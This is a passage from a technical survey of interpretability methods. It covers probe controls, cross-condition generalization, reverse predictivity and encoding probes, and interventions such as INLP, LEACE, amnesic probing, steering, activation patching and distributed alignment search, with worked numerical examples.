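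Hewitt and colleagues used this theory to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They accepted the theorem but concluded that estimating mutual information is not the purpose of probing. A network's processing is useful when it makes a property available to a limited decoder, and a probe's held-out loss estimates how available the property is.

This reply justifies probing, but the other controls are still needed. A layer with random weights can also make the XOR of x1 and x2 linearly decodable, so an increase in usable information need not come from training.

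### Linear and nonlinear probes

The right probe depends on the claim being tested. A powerful probe gives the best estimate of whether the activations contain some information, although Pimentel's theorem largely settles that question in advance. If the claim is that the next layer could pick up a concept with a weighted sum, the probe should be linear. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property.

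The disagreement affects how researchers interpret a probe's errors. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a nonlinear probe often labeled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. The linear probe did this much less. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the nonlinear probe was itself combining separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun", and so reflected the network less faithfully. Pimentel and colleagues answered that more accurate probes should mislead less overall. Hewitt and Liang's worry is more relevant to questions about what later layers can readily access, because the combinations the probe makes are not part of the network.

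Nonlinear probes can still find things that simpler ones miss. In identifying the word on which another word depends grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single weight matrix. But the probe with a hidden layer also scored higher on the control task, 93.0% compared with 82.4%, so its extra points may reflect its capacity to learn. Across the 247 tasks of Acs and colleagues, average accuracy differed by less than 0.25 points between linear and nonlinear probes.

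Even a linear probe can memorize labels. A linear probe on ELMo memorized enough random tags to reach 71.2% accuracy, and with more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can fit almost any labels. A linear probe's failure also doesn't show that a network does not use a concept, because later layers have nonlinear units and can decode what a linear probe can't.

### Controls in studies from 2025 and 2026

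Some recent work still uses control tasks in their original form. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns a random part of speech to each distinct word in its dataset and reports selectivity alongside accuracy.

Other studies randomize labels separately for each example. *To See or To Please* and *Knowing Before Answering*, both from 2026, found chance accuracy on held-out data with random or shuffled labels. This check can expose a leak between the training and held-out sets, but it is much easier to pass than a control task, because even a probe that has memorized every training label will score at chance on held-out data. For a truth probe, a closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control would assign each city a random label and apply it to every statement about that city.

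*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) puts more weight on the input baseline. The study followed OLMo-2 1B, an open language model, through early training, using probes to distinguish morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". The probes averaged about 95% accuracy by training step 4,000, but a single word in each pair is enough to tell which sentence is morally loaded.

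Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 harder sentence pairs in which the moral difference depends on context, such as lying to parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a brother. A classifier using only word counts still reached 63%, so the study used 63% rather than 50% as the baseline for the probes. The study also trained probes on three types of sentence and tested them on a fourth that shared almost none of the contrasting words, so a probe that had only learned a list of words would fail.

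The saved models also included one from step 0, which served as an untrained control. Probes on that model scored below 60%, and the simpler moral probe passed 60% by step 1,000. However, the study did not hold out particular words, test on paraphrases or swap in misleading words, though it described all three checks as standard.

### Why use remains untested

A probe passes all four controls if it can't memorize random labels well, its description length is short, and it does far better than probes on an untrained copy of the model or on the input. Passing them all is good evidence that training made the concept, or something closely correlated with it, easy to read at that layer.

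But all these scores depend only on the inputs, the labels and the layers up to where the researcher records the activations, so none would change if the later layers ignored the probe's direction. To find out whether the model uses the concept, a researcher has to intervene on the activations.

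## Geometric measures that separate a learned variable from a random mixture

A probe can score equally well on a variable that has its own stable direction in the activations and on an arbitrary combination that a high-dimensional mixture makes separable. Neuroscientists ran into this problem early because they use linear classifiers to decode variables from recordings of many neurons. To tell the two cases apart, they began measuring how the activity patterns are arranged.

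### Mixed selectivity

*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) describes single neurons in the prefrontal cortex that respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task, a property called mixed selectivity. Suppose an animal sees a shape that is either a square (a = 1) or a circle (a = 0), and either blue (b = 1) or red (b = 0). A neuron that fires at a rate of 3a + 2b mixes the two variables linearly, while one that fires only for blue squares, at a rate proportional to ab, mixes them nonlinearly.

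If every neuron mixes linearly, the average responses to the four conditions form a parallelogram, so a linear readout can't separate the XOR. Nonlinear mixing can make all 16 dichotomies separable. The number of separable dichotomies is therefore a measure of dimensionality, which Rigotti and colleagues used. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, use a related measure called shattering dimensionality, which is a linear decoder's average accuracy over all the dichotomies that split the conditions into equal halves. High dimensionality is useful to a brain because it lets a simple readout produce many different responses to the same inputs.

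### A worked example with four conditions

Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is a stricter test than ordinary decoding because it tests a decoder on conditions that were absent from its training data. Ordinary decoding tests on held-out data from the same conditions. To measure CCGP, a researcher trains a decoder for *a* using only conditions where *b* is 0, then tests it where *b* is 1. Bernardi and colleagues average the result over all the ways of choosing training and test conditions.

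The table compares two three-unit codes, the factorized code (0, a, b) and the mixture (a XOR b, a, b). The scores come from shape probes trained only on the red stimuli, and a positive score means "square".

| Stimulus | Factorized code | Score | Mixture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (0, 0, 0) | −0.5 | (0, 0, 0) | −1 |
| Red square | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Blue circle | (0, 0, 1) | −0.5 | (1, 0, 1) | 0 |
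| Blue square | (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 1, 1) | 0 |

A probe trained on all four stimuli can decode shape perfectly from either code by reading the second unit. The probe trained on red stimuli alone transfers to blue stimuli only in the factorized code. In the mixture, both blue stimuli fall on the boundary, so with any noise the probe is right half the time. The same cancellation can reduce a truth probe to chance on a new topic.

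The mixture's four points are all equally far apart. Four random patterns across many neurons are nearly equidistant too, so the mixture has almost the same shape as they do, up to rotation and scale, even though it may look too orderly to be random. Rotating the points makes every neuron respond to a blend of all the variables without changing what a linear decoder can do.

Many codes fall between these extremes. If the first unit holds s·(a XOR b), the shape direction is (s, 1, 0) for red stimuli and (−s, 1, 0) for blue ones. The cosine of the angle between them is

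α = (1 − s²)/(1 + s²)

Bernardi and colleagues call a measure of this kind the parallelism score. At s = 0.5, α is 0.6. Every dichotomy is separable, yet the probe trained on the red stimuli still classifies both blue stimuli correctly. A representation can therefore be high-dimensional and still allow good transfer.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, connect α to the error of a transferred probe. If the scores are roughly Gaussian and the researcher moves the threshold to the midpoint of the blue averages, the error is about

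Φ(−α·D/2)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution and D is the distance between the blue averages, in standard deviations of the noise along the probe. For D = 4, the error is 2.3% at α = 1, 11.5% at α = 0.6 and 50% at α = 0.

### What transfer showed in monkeys and networks

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. The animals saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button, and some correct responses earned a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses changed without warning, so the monkeys had to infer which of two sets of rules, or contexts, was in force. The task's eight conditions can be split into equal halves in 35 ways.

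Just after an image appeared, a linear decoder could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, shortly before the image, decoding accuracy was similar but CCGP was about 80%, a difference between the two codes that ordinary decoding could not detect.

Transfer also seemed to track behavior more closely than decoding accuracy did. When the monkeys made errors, CCGP for context fell significantly in all three brain areas studied, while decoding accuracy did not fall significantly. This contrast is weaker than it sounds because the average drops in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex were almost the same size, 0.069 for CCGP and 0.063 for decoding, but the decoding estimate was about three times as noisy.

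An artificial network gives a cleaner test because its designers know which variables it had to learn. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as even or odd and as above 4 or not. All 35 dichotomies of the digits were decodable from the last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 96%. Only the two dichotomies that the network was trained to output had a CCGP significantly above that of randomly placed points.

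Zeng and Wang (2026) applied these measures to language models in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. They turned the monkeys' task into text, with made-up words such as "baf" instead of images, and gave it to Llama and Qwen models. In some sessions, a model corrected its answers for the other words after a single error, as if it had inferred that the context had changed. Context had a more abstract geometry in these sessions than in those where the model relearned word by word. Training the higher layers toward this geometry made the inference sessions 2.7 times as common. This supports a role for the geometry, though such training can also change other things in the network.

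A variable can fail the transfer test while a system is using it. To choose a response, the monkeys had to combine context with the image. This requires nonlinear mixing, which can lower CCGP. Bernardi and colleagues suggest this may be why context stopped transferring in prefrontal cortex after the image appeared, but they had too few neurons to test it.

### The definition of a linear world model

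CCGP compares a few discrete conditions. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, extend the idea to continuous variables and ask how much of a network's activity a set of variables accounts for. In the image-processing networks they studied, these variables, called factors, are properties such as an object's position.

Let z̃ be the list of factors, rescaled so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and none correlates with another. An activation h(x) implements a linear world model of those factors, with residual level σ², if

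h(x) = W·z̃(x) + μ + ε(x)

where W is a fixed matrix, μ is a constant vector, the residual ε is uncorrelated with the factors, and the variance of ε is at most σ² times the variance of W·z̃. With σ² = 0.1, the factors account for at least 1/1.1, or 91%, of the variance in the activations. Ordinary linear decoding needs only some direction from which a probe can recover each factor, however little of the variance lies along it.

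Their first proposition, which follows from the kernel theory of random features, explains why decoding is weak evidence for such a model. With at least kK²R²/(eδ) random features, a linear readout can recover k factors with a total mean squared error of at most e, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here K bounds the size of each feature and R measures how complicated the factors are as functions of the input. In the limit of infinite width, the factors can therefore be decoded even though the features are random, but the proposition does not establish whether a layer of ordinary width is wide enough.

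### Three diagnostics

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three measures that can be low even when a probe is perfect.

**Reverse predictivity** swaps the probe's input and output. A linear regression predicts the activations from the factors z, and its score is the share of the activations' variance that it explains:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖h − W_rev·z − μ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

Here E is an average over inputs, and W_rev and μ are the best-fitting weights and constant. Suppose 12 entries of a 768-dimensional activation hold 12 independent factors, and the other 756 hold unrelated numbers with the same variance as the factors. A probe can recover every factor exactly, so the forward R² (the share of the factors' variance that the probe explains) is 1. The reverse R² is 12/768, or 1.6%, because the factors explain none of the variance in the other 756 entries.

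A low value is hard to interpret without knowing the highest value possible. A linear function of r independent factors can vary in at most r directions, and no r directions have more variance than the top r principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The ceiling is therefore

C_r = (λ_1 + … + λ_r)/(λ_1 + … + λ_d)

where λ_i is the variance along component i and d is the number of dimensions.

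Dividing reverse R² by its ceiling can hide a problem. In the four-condition example, with shape and color as the factors, the factorized code has a reverse R² of 1 and the mixture has 2/3, because the XOR accounts for a third of the mixture's variance. But the mixture varies equally in three directions, so its ceiling is also 2/3. It therefore reaches 100% of its ceiling even though its shape probe fails to transfer. Kutluozen and colleagues recommend reporting the ratio alongside the raw value.

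**Spectral concentration** measures whether the factors occupy the leading directions. The researcher keeps the top r components, rescales them to equal variance and computes the reverse R² again. This gives the average share of variance in the leading components that the factors explain linearly.

**Transfer** works like CCGP. The researcher trains a probe on images in one visual style and tests it on images in another style with the same kinds of objects and positions.

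Low scores rule out a linear world model of the chosen factors, but high scores don't prove that one exists.

### A simulation with known factors

Kutluozen and colleagues first applied the measures to a network whose factors they controlled. They passed two random numbers through 256 fixed random cosine waves and fed the result to a small ReLU network. Some copies of the network kept their random weights, while others were trained to output the two numbers through a linear readout. Half of the trained networks also had weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The table shows the results at a width of 1,024. In this experiment, the last column shows how probes performed outside the range of values used to train them.

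| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | R² outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without it | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Random | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The random network was already almost perfectly decodable at a width of about 100. At the largest width, only reverse predictivity separated it sharply from the trained networks, because wide random features also extrapolated well. Even this difference would have been less clear if scores had been measured relative to their ceiling. The random network's top two components held about 25% of its variance, so a reverse R² of 0.2 was roughly four-fifths of the maximum it could reach.

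Weight decay changed the geometry without changing the forward score. Reading a number from a low-variance direction requires large readout weights, so penalizing those weights favors representations that encode the numbers in high-variance directions. Training on a variable therefore does not by itself make that variable dominate the activations.

### Results for DINOv3

The main experiment used DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer trained on images without human labels. Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes in each of two cartoon styles, one underwater and one set in the Wild West. Each scene had four people and two animals, and the factors were their 12 position coordinates. These are the scores for DINOv3's 768-dimensional summary of each image, compared with the same architecture at random weights:

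| Measure | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of the ceiling reached | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation after transfer to the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The two forward comparisons differ because the random network's features had much less variance, so a fixed penalty on the probe's weights restricted the probe more on that network. Tuning the penalty for each network doubled the random network's score and removed much of the apparent benefit of training. Reverse R² hardly depended on the penalty.

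DINOv3 therefore lies between the two extremes. Positions are far more prominent in it than in a random network, but they account for only about a third of the variance they could. Five other vision transformers gave similar results. Within the DINOv3 family, the largest model had a higher forward R² than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse R² (0.17 against 0.26), so a concept can become easier to decode while its share of the activations shrinks.

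The reverse scores are less impressive when compared with those from raw pixels. Kutluozen and colleagues shrank the same scenes to 32 by 32 pixels and used the pixels in place of activations, which gave a forward R² of 0.995, a reverse R² of 0.17 and a share of the ceiling of 0.42. DINOv3 did no better on forward decoding or share of the ceiling. The large gap between trained and random weights may partly reflect how badly the random network scrambles its input. Transfer between styles is better evidence that training created stable position directions, but the probe had to be rescaled on the new style, and its R² was then only 0.16 one way and 0.31 the other.

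Random networks sometimes score higher than trained ones. On dSprites, a dataset of single white shapes on a black background, DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.09, compared with 0.61 for random weights, although its forward R² was higher (0.42 against 0.16). Position and size account for much of the variation in such simple images, so a network whose representation stays close to its input scores highly without learning anything. An untrained ResNet-50, a different kind of image network, also transferred better between the two cartoon styles than the trained one, with a correlation of 0.46 against 0.27.

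The result also depends on how the researcher encodes the factors. On 3D Shapes, another dataset of simple images, DINOv3's reverse R² was 0.56 below that of random weights when cyclic factors were encoded as sines and cosines, but 0.08 above it when every factor was a single number.

### Encoding probes

Reverse predictivity tests one set of factors as a whole. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, use the same reversal to compare several sets with each other. Their encoding probe has three steps:

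1. Fit a linear regression that predicts the activations from all candidate features together, such as the speaker's identity, speech sounds and acoustic measurements.
2. Remove one set of features and fit the regression again.
3. Measure how much the unexplained variance, 1 − R², rises on held-out data.

The rise is what that set contributes beyond the others. Ordinary probe scores can't be compared this way. In the speech model wav2vec2, probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but the two tasks differ in difficulty, so we can't tell from these figures which property shapes the activations more. Speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity on the encoding measure.

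Shen and colleagues found the clearest gap between decoding and encoding in a copy of wav2vec2 that they had fine-tuned to identify speakers. A probe could still decode speech sounds above the baseline from the model's top layers, but this information made up a negligible part of those layers. Removing speech sounds from the encoding probe barely changed the unexplained variance, while removing speaker identity raised it almost to 1.

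Encoding probes can also test for a confound, as long as the researcher includes it among the features. Control tasks had shown that a probe for grammar may succeed by identifying words. In BERT, removing grammatical features from the regression raised the unexplained variance in the activations even when word embeddings were kept, so the activations contained grammatical information that a linear function of those embeddings did not capture.

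The ranking of features depends on which candidates are included. A set can explain more variance just because it has more dimensions or a richer description, and two nearly identical sets can each seem unimportant because either can replace the other. Shen and colleagues therefore also removed some sets together.

### Variance and use

Reverse predictivity, spectral concentration and encoding probes all measure how much of the activations' variance a concept accounts for, but a concept that accounts for little variance can still have a large effect on the output, and vice versa. Suppose a network has two independent hidden units, x1, which is 0 or 0.01 with equal probability, and x2, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the output is 100·x1, the reverse R² is 0.01% for x1 and 99.99% for x2, but only x1 affects the output. This can happen in a real network when a later layer has large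 weights on a low-variance direction. Lampinen and colleagues' networks, for example, accurately output an XOR that explained little of the variance.

A single concept in a language model is especially likely to score low. If 1,000 independent features each had their own direction and equal variance, each would have a reverse R² of 0.1%, even with a perfectly linear code. The ceiling for a single feature would be equally low, which helps in interpreting the score, but one high-variance direction elsewhere in the activations would raise the ceiling without affecting the concept. Kutluozen and colleagues add that factors a network encodes along a curve score low on their linear measures, and that transfer tests are better suited to sparse or low-variance features.

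They tested only vision models, although they expect the diagnostics to apply unchanged to language models. For a truth probe, transfer is the easiest of the three diagnostics to adopt, since a researcher can train the probe on statements about cities and test it on statements about chemistry. To use reverse predictivity, the researcher would first have to decide which other factors to measure, and there is no agreed list of the properties that vary across ordinary text.

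## How interventions test whether a model uses a concept

To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers usually remove the concept from an activation, push the activation toward the concept, or replace the activation with its value on another input. These interventions support different claims, and any of them can give misleading results.

### Stating what the experiment estimates

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers should first state their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. They sort questions with a three-level ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For refusals by a language model, the levels are:

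1. **Association.** Does the activation predict whether the model refuses? A probe answers this.
2. **Intervention.** How does the refusal rate change, on average over a set of prompts, if we edit the activation in a specified way?
3. **Counterfactual.** On this particular prompt, where the model complied, would a different activation have made it refuse?

Evidence from one level does not establish a claim at a higher level. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the papers' methods supported.

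For a truth probe, a researcher might estimate the average change in the log-odds of "yes" when the layer 14 activation is moved along the probe's direction, from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. The researcher also has to specify which questions this average covers. In a deterministic network, it is easy to run the same prompt with and without an edit, but much harder to know whether the edit changed only the concept.

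### Removing a direction

The simplest removal takes a probe's weight vector, scales it to length 1 and subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (w·h)w

Since w·w = 1, the new score w·h′ is zero for every input, so the probe can no longer distinguish between inputs. If the model's output then gets worse, something along that direction was contributing to the output. In the earlier network whose output was x1, removing the direction of the probe for x2 leaves every output unchanged, which is the correct result because the network does not use x2.

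Projecting out a single probe's direction often leaves some information about the concept in the activations. Suppose a concept has two equally common values, and the average of a two-unit activation is (1, 1) for one value and (−1, −1) for the other. Each unit also has independent Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first unit and 2 in the second. The best linear probe has weights proportional to (4, 1), favoring the less noisy first unit, and is 87% accurate. After its direction is projected out, the averages are (−0.18, 0.71) and (0.18, −0.71), so a new probe can still reach about 65% accuracy.

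Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the removal. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weight matrix W, to predict the concept from the current activations.
2. Project the activations onto the nullspace of W, which is the set of vectors that W maps to zero.
3. Repeat both steps until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

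Ravfogel and colleagues removed linearly decodable gender information from word embeddings. After 35 rounds of removal, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. A language model's nonlinear later layers might likewise still use a concept after linear removal.

Each round also removes everything else that lies along the direction. In the two-unit example, a second round would remove the only direction left, leaving nothing of the activation.

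### Erasing all linear information at once

*LEACE* (2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure, a method that needs no repeated training. It relies on a theorem that, for any convex loss, such as logistic regression's, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if every class has the same average activation. This is because a linear predictor's average output for a class depends only on the class's average activation, and with a convex loss, variation around that average output can't reduce the expected loss. The converse of the theorem also holds for logistic regression's loss.

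LEACE equalizes the class averages while changing the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W now stands for a transformation that gives the activations equal variance in all directions, and W⁺ reverses it. P projects onto the directions in which the transformed activations are correlated with the label. If the concept has two values and the covariance matrix Σ is invertible, the formula simplifies to

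r(h) = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·Δ)] Δ, with w = Σ⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the difference between the two class averages. LEACE thus measures the concept along w but subtracts it along Δ, much as a feature's probe vector can differ from its representation vector. In the two-unit example, it subtracts (4h1 + h2)/5 from both units. Both class averages become zero, while the difference between the units, which the concept does not affect, survives.

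A simpler alternative, mean projection, removes the component of the activations along Δ itself. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less.

These guarantees apply to a dataset as a whole. Gender might not be linearly decodable across all biographies but still be decodable among nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues make this point about removal in general, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes it about LEACE. The 2026 paper adds that even when classes have equal averages, a linear score can still be informative as measured by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one.

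### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to test which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They trained a probe for each property, removed the property from the last layer's activations and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any property was removed was about 94%.

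The experiment included two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions, because any large edit may do damage. The second gave the model back the correct labels for the property and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
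|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is decodable but apparently unused. The probes predicted them more accurately than the 59% achievable by always guessing the most common label, yet removing the phrase-boundary information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Adding the labels back restored performance for every property except grammatical relations, where accuracy recovered only to 73.8%.

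Elazar and colleagues reported that probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removing a property. Across the six properties, the rank correlation had a magnitude of only about 0.09, but this figure does not account for the random control. If we rank the properties by how much more damage targeted removal did than random removal, the correlation is about 0.6. Six properties are too few to distinguish either value from zero.

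The result for phrase boundaries also applies only to the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed phrase-boundary information from earlier layers, accuracy fell most when they removed it around layers 5 to 7. BERT may therefore use this information in its middle layers and carry it to the last layer without using it there.

The effect also varied greatly between types of word, which an average over all words would hide. In the version with hidden words, removing the coarse part of speech cut accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%.

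### Amnesic probing with smaller edits

BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions destroys almost everything. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the six experiments with less destructive methods. Each cell gives word accuracy after removing the property, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions:

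| Method | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so those results were not evidence that the model uses those properties. Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions, and targeted removal did more damage than random removal every time. They also gave much smaller estimates of the damage. For the removal of grammatical relations, the estimate fell from about 85 points with INLP to 15 or 7.

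Comparing layers gives stronger evidence that decodability and use can differ. When *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, word accuracy fell most at layer 11, although probes for part of speech do best at earlier layers. The layer where a probe does best may therefore not be the layer where an intervention has the largest effect.

### Damage to correlated features

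The random control can't detect damage to features correlated with the concept, because random directions rarely line up with them. In the earlier example, the units x1 and x2 agree on 90% of inputs, and the network outputs x1 and ignores x2. The average of (x1, x2) is (0.9, 1) when x2 is 1 and (0.1, 0) when x2 is 0, so Δ = (0.8, 1). Erasing x2 with LEACE therefore changes x1 to x1 − 0.8(x2 − 0.5), which shifts the output by 0.4 on every input even though the network never uses x2.

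As long as x1 is intact, a probe can still predict x2 from it, and better estimation can't change that. A researcher working with this dataset therefore has to choose between leaving x2 partly decodable and damaging x1.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that INLP can do this damage even when the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly. A max-margin probe will also use main-task features if they match the concept label on the examples closest to the boundary, because using them widens the margin. Projecting out the probe's direction then mixes or removes task features.

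To measure the damage done by removing a concept, Kumar and colleagues built classifiers that did not use the concept, by training each one only on examples where the concept had the same value. For one classifier, which detected contradictions between sentences, the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Removing the concept with INLP should not have affected this classifier, but it reduced the classifier to random guessing whenever the concept and the task were correlated in the data used for removal. Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that the classifier used negation.

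Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any removal method on such a classifier first. Researchers can also balance the data so that the concept is independent of the other features that matter. In the two-unit example, Δ would then be (0, 1), and LEACE would leave x1 alone. Balancing works only for features the researcher has thought of, and too many rounds of INLP can still destroy the activation. On a synthetic dataset, INLP eventually removed all task information at every level of correlation.

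### Steering

Steering adds a direction instead of removing one:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v may be a probe's weights or the difference between two class averages, and the number α sets the steering strength. For example, if the model becomes steadily more polite as α increases, moving along v is enough to change politeness on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues call such a direction a control handle. This test doesn't show whether the model relies on that direction when nobody is steering it.

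A failure to steer is also ambiguous, because the probe's direction may be good for measuring the concept but poor for changing it. For example, the probe vector for "cat" also lowered the "happy" score. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that probes steered text less effectively than methods that use a model's own output vectors, and suggested that the probes had learned spurious correlations.

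Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, avoid the probe altogether. Suppose a model is about to continue "The key" with "is", and the researcher wants to change the subject's number from singular to plural. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the margin L, which is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is".
2. Find the gradient of L with respect to the activation, which is the direction that raises the margin fastest.
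3. Move the activation a small distance in that direction, h ← h + α∇L, and repeat a few times.

At the last layer, the gradient is the output vector for "are" minus the output vector for "is". Khorasani and colleagues judge edits by completeness (whether the intended property changed) and selectivity (whether unrelated properties stayed the same). They report a better combination of the two than earlier methods.

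However, this method has a drawback as a test of use: it picks the direction that favors "are", so it can change the verb whether or not the model has an internal variable for grammatical number. A probe's direction comes from labels rather than the output, so steering with it is less certain to work.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the model computes on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with two prompts:

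1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the saved one.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one prompt with its activation from another. If the model's answer changes, the component carries enough information to change the answer in that context. Patching can also test sufficiency and necessity separately, using one prompt that mentions the Eiffel Tower and one that names no landmark. Copying the component's activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the other prompt tests whether the component is sufficient to produce "Paris". Copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary.

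A patch of the whole component does not isolate a concept, because the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum also differ in age, shape and much else. To test a single direction v of length 1, a researcher copies only the part along v from input A into input B:

h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

For a truth probe, A could be a true statement and B a false one. If the patch makes the model accept the false statement, and patching random directions does not, the model's answer depends on something along the probe's direction.

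### Distributed alignment search

Patching can also test a complete hypothesis about how a network computes its answer. In causal abstraction, the researcher compares the network with a simpler causal model, whose variables have clear meanings, by making the same swap in both. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the two give the same output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* applied this method to the network that added three digits.

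The result depends on where in the network the researcher looks for each variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network that computes the AND of two inputs, x1 and x2. Its hidden units hold a version of the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

- H1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
- H2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

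The output is "true" if H1 + H2 − 1.8 is above zero. If H1 stores x1, then replacing H1 on the input (0, 1) with its value on (1, 1) should make the output true. But H1 becomes 0.60 while H2 stays at 0.94, so the total is −0.26 and the output stays false. If we instead rotate the hidden activation back by 20 degrees, replace the first coordinate with its value on (1, 1), and then undo the rotation, the total is 0.08 and the output is true. The network stores x1 separately, along a direction that combines both units.

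Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically:

1. Choose a causal model and the variable to look for.
2. Rotate the activations from a base input and a source input with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Copy the first k rotated coordinates from the source to the base, reverse the rotation and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent until the network's output matches the causal model's prediction as often as possible.

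The remaining coordinates may hold other variables or activity that does not affect behavior. With k = 1, step 3 is the same as the patch along a single direction, except that training chooses the direction for its effect on the output. The original method requires searching for the right k by hand, while a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it.

High accuracy on new pairs of inputs is evidence that swapping the variable in this subspace changes behavior as the causal model predicts. It does not show what the subspace represents. In a model that judged whether one sentence implied another, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that scored 100% for the relation between two words, but it turned out to hold the words' identities, not their relation.

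### Two copies of one variable

A variable can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it. Suppose a network stores a variable c, which is 0 or 1, in two units, a and b, and its output is min(1, a + b). On ordinary inputs, both units equal c and so does the output. A probe can decode c perfectly from either unit. The table gives the output after various edits:

| Edit | Output when c = 1 | Output when c = 0 |
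|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Set a to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set b to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set a to 1 | 1 | 1 |

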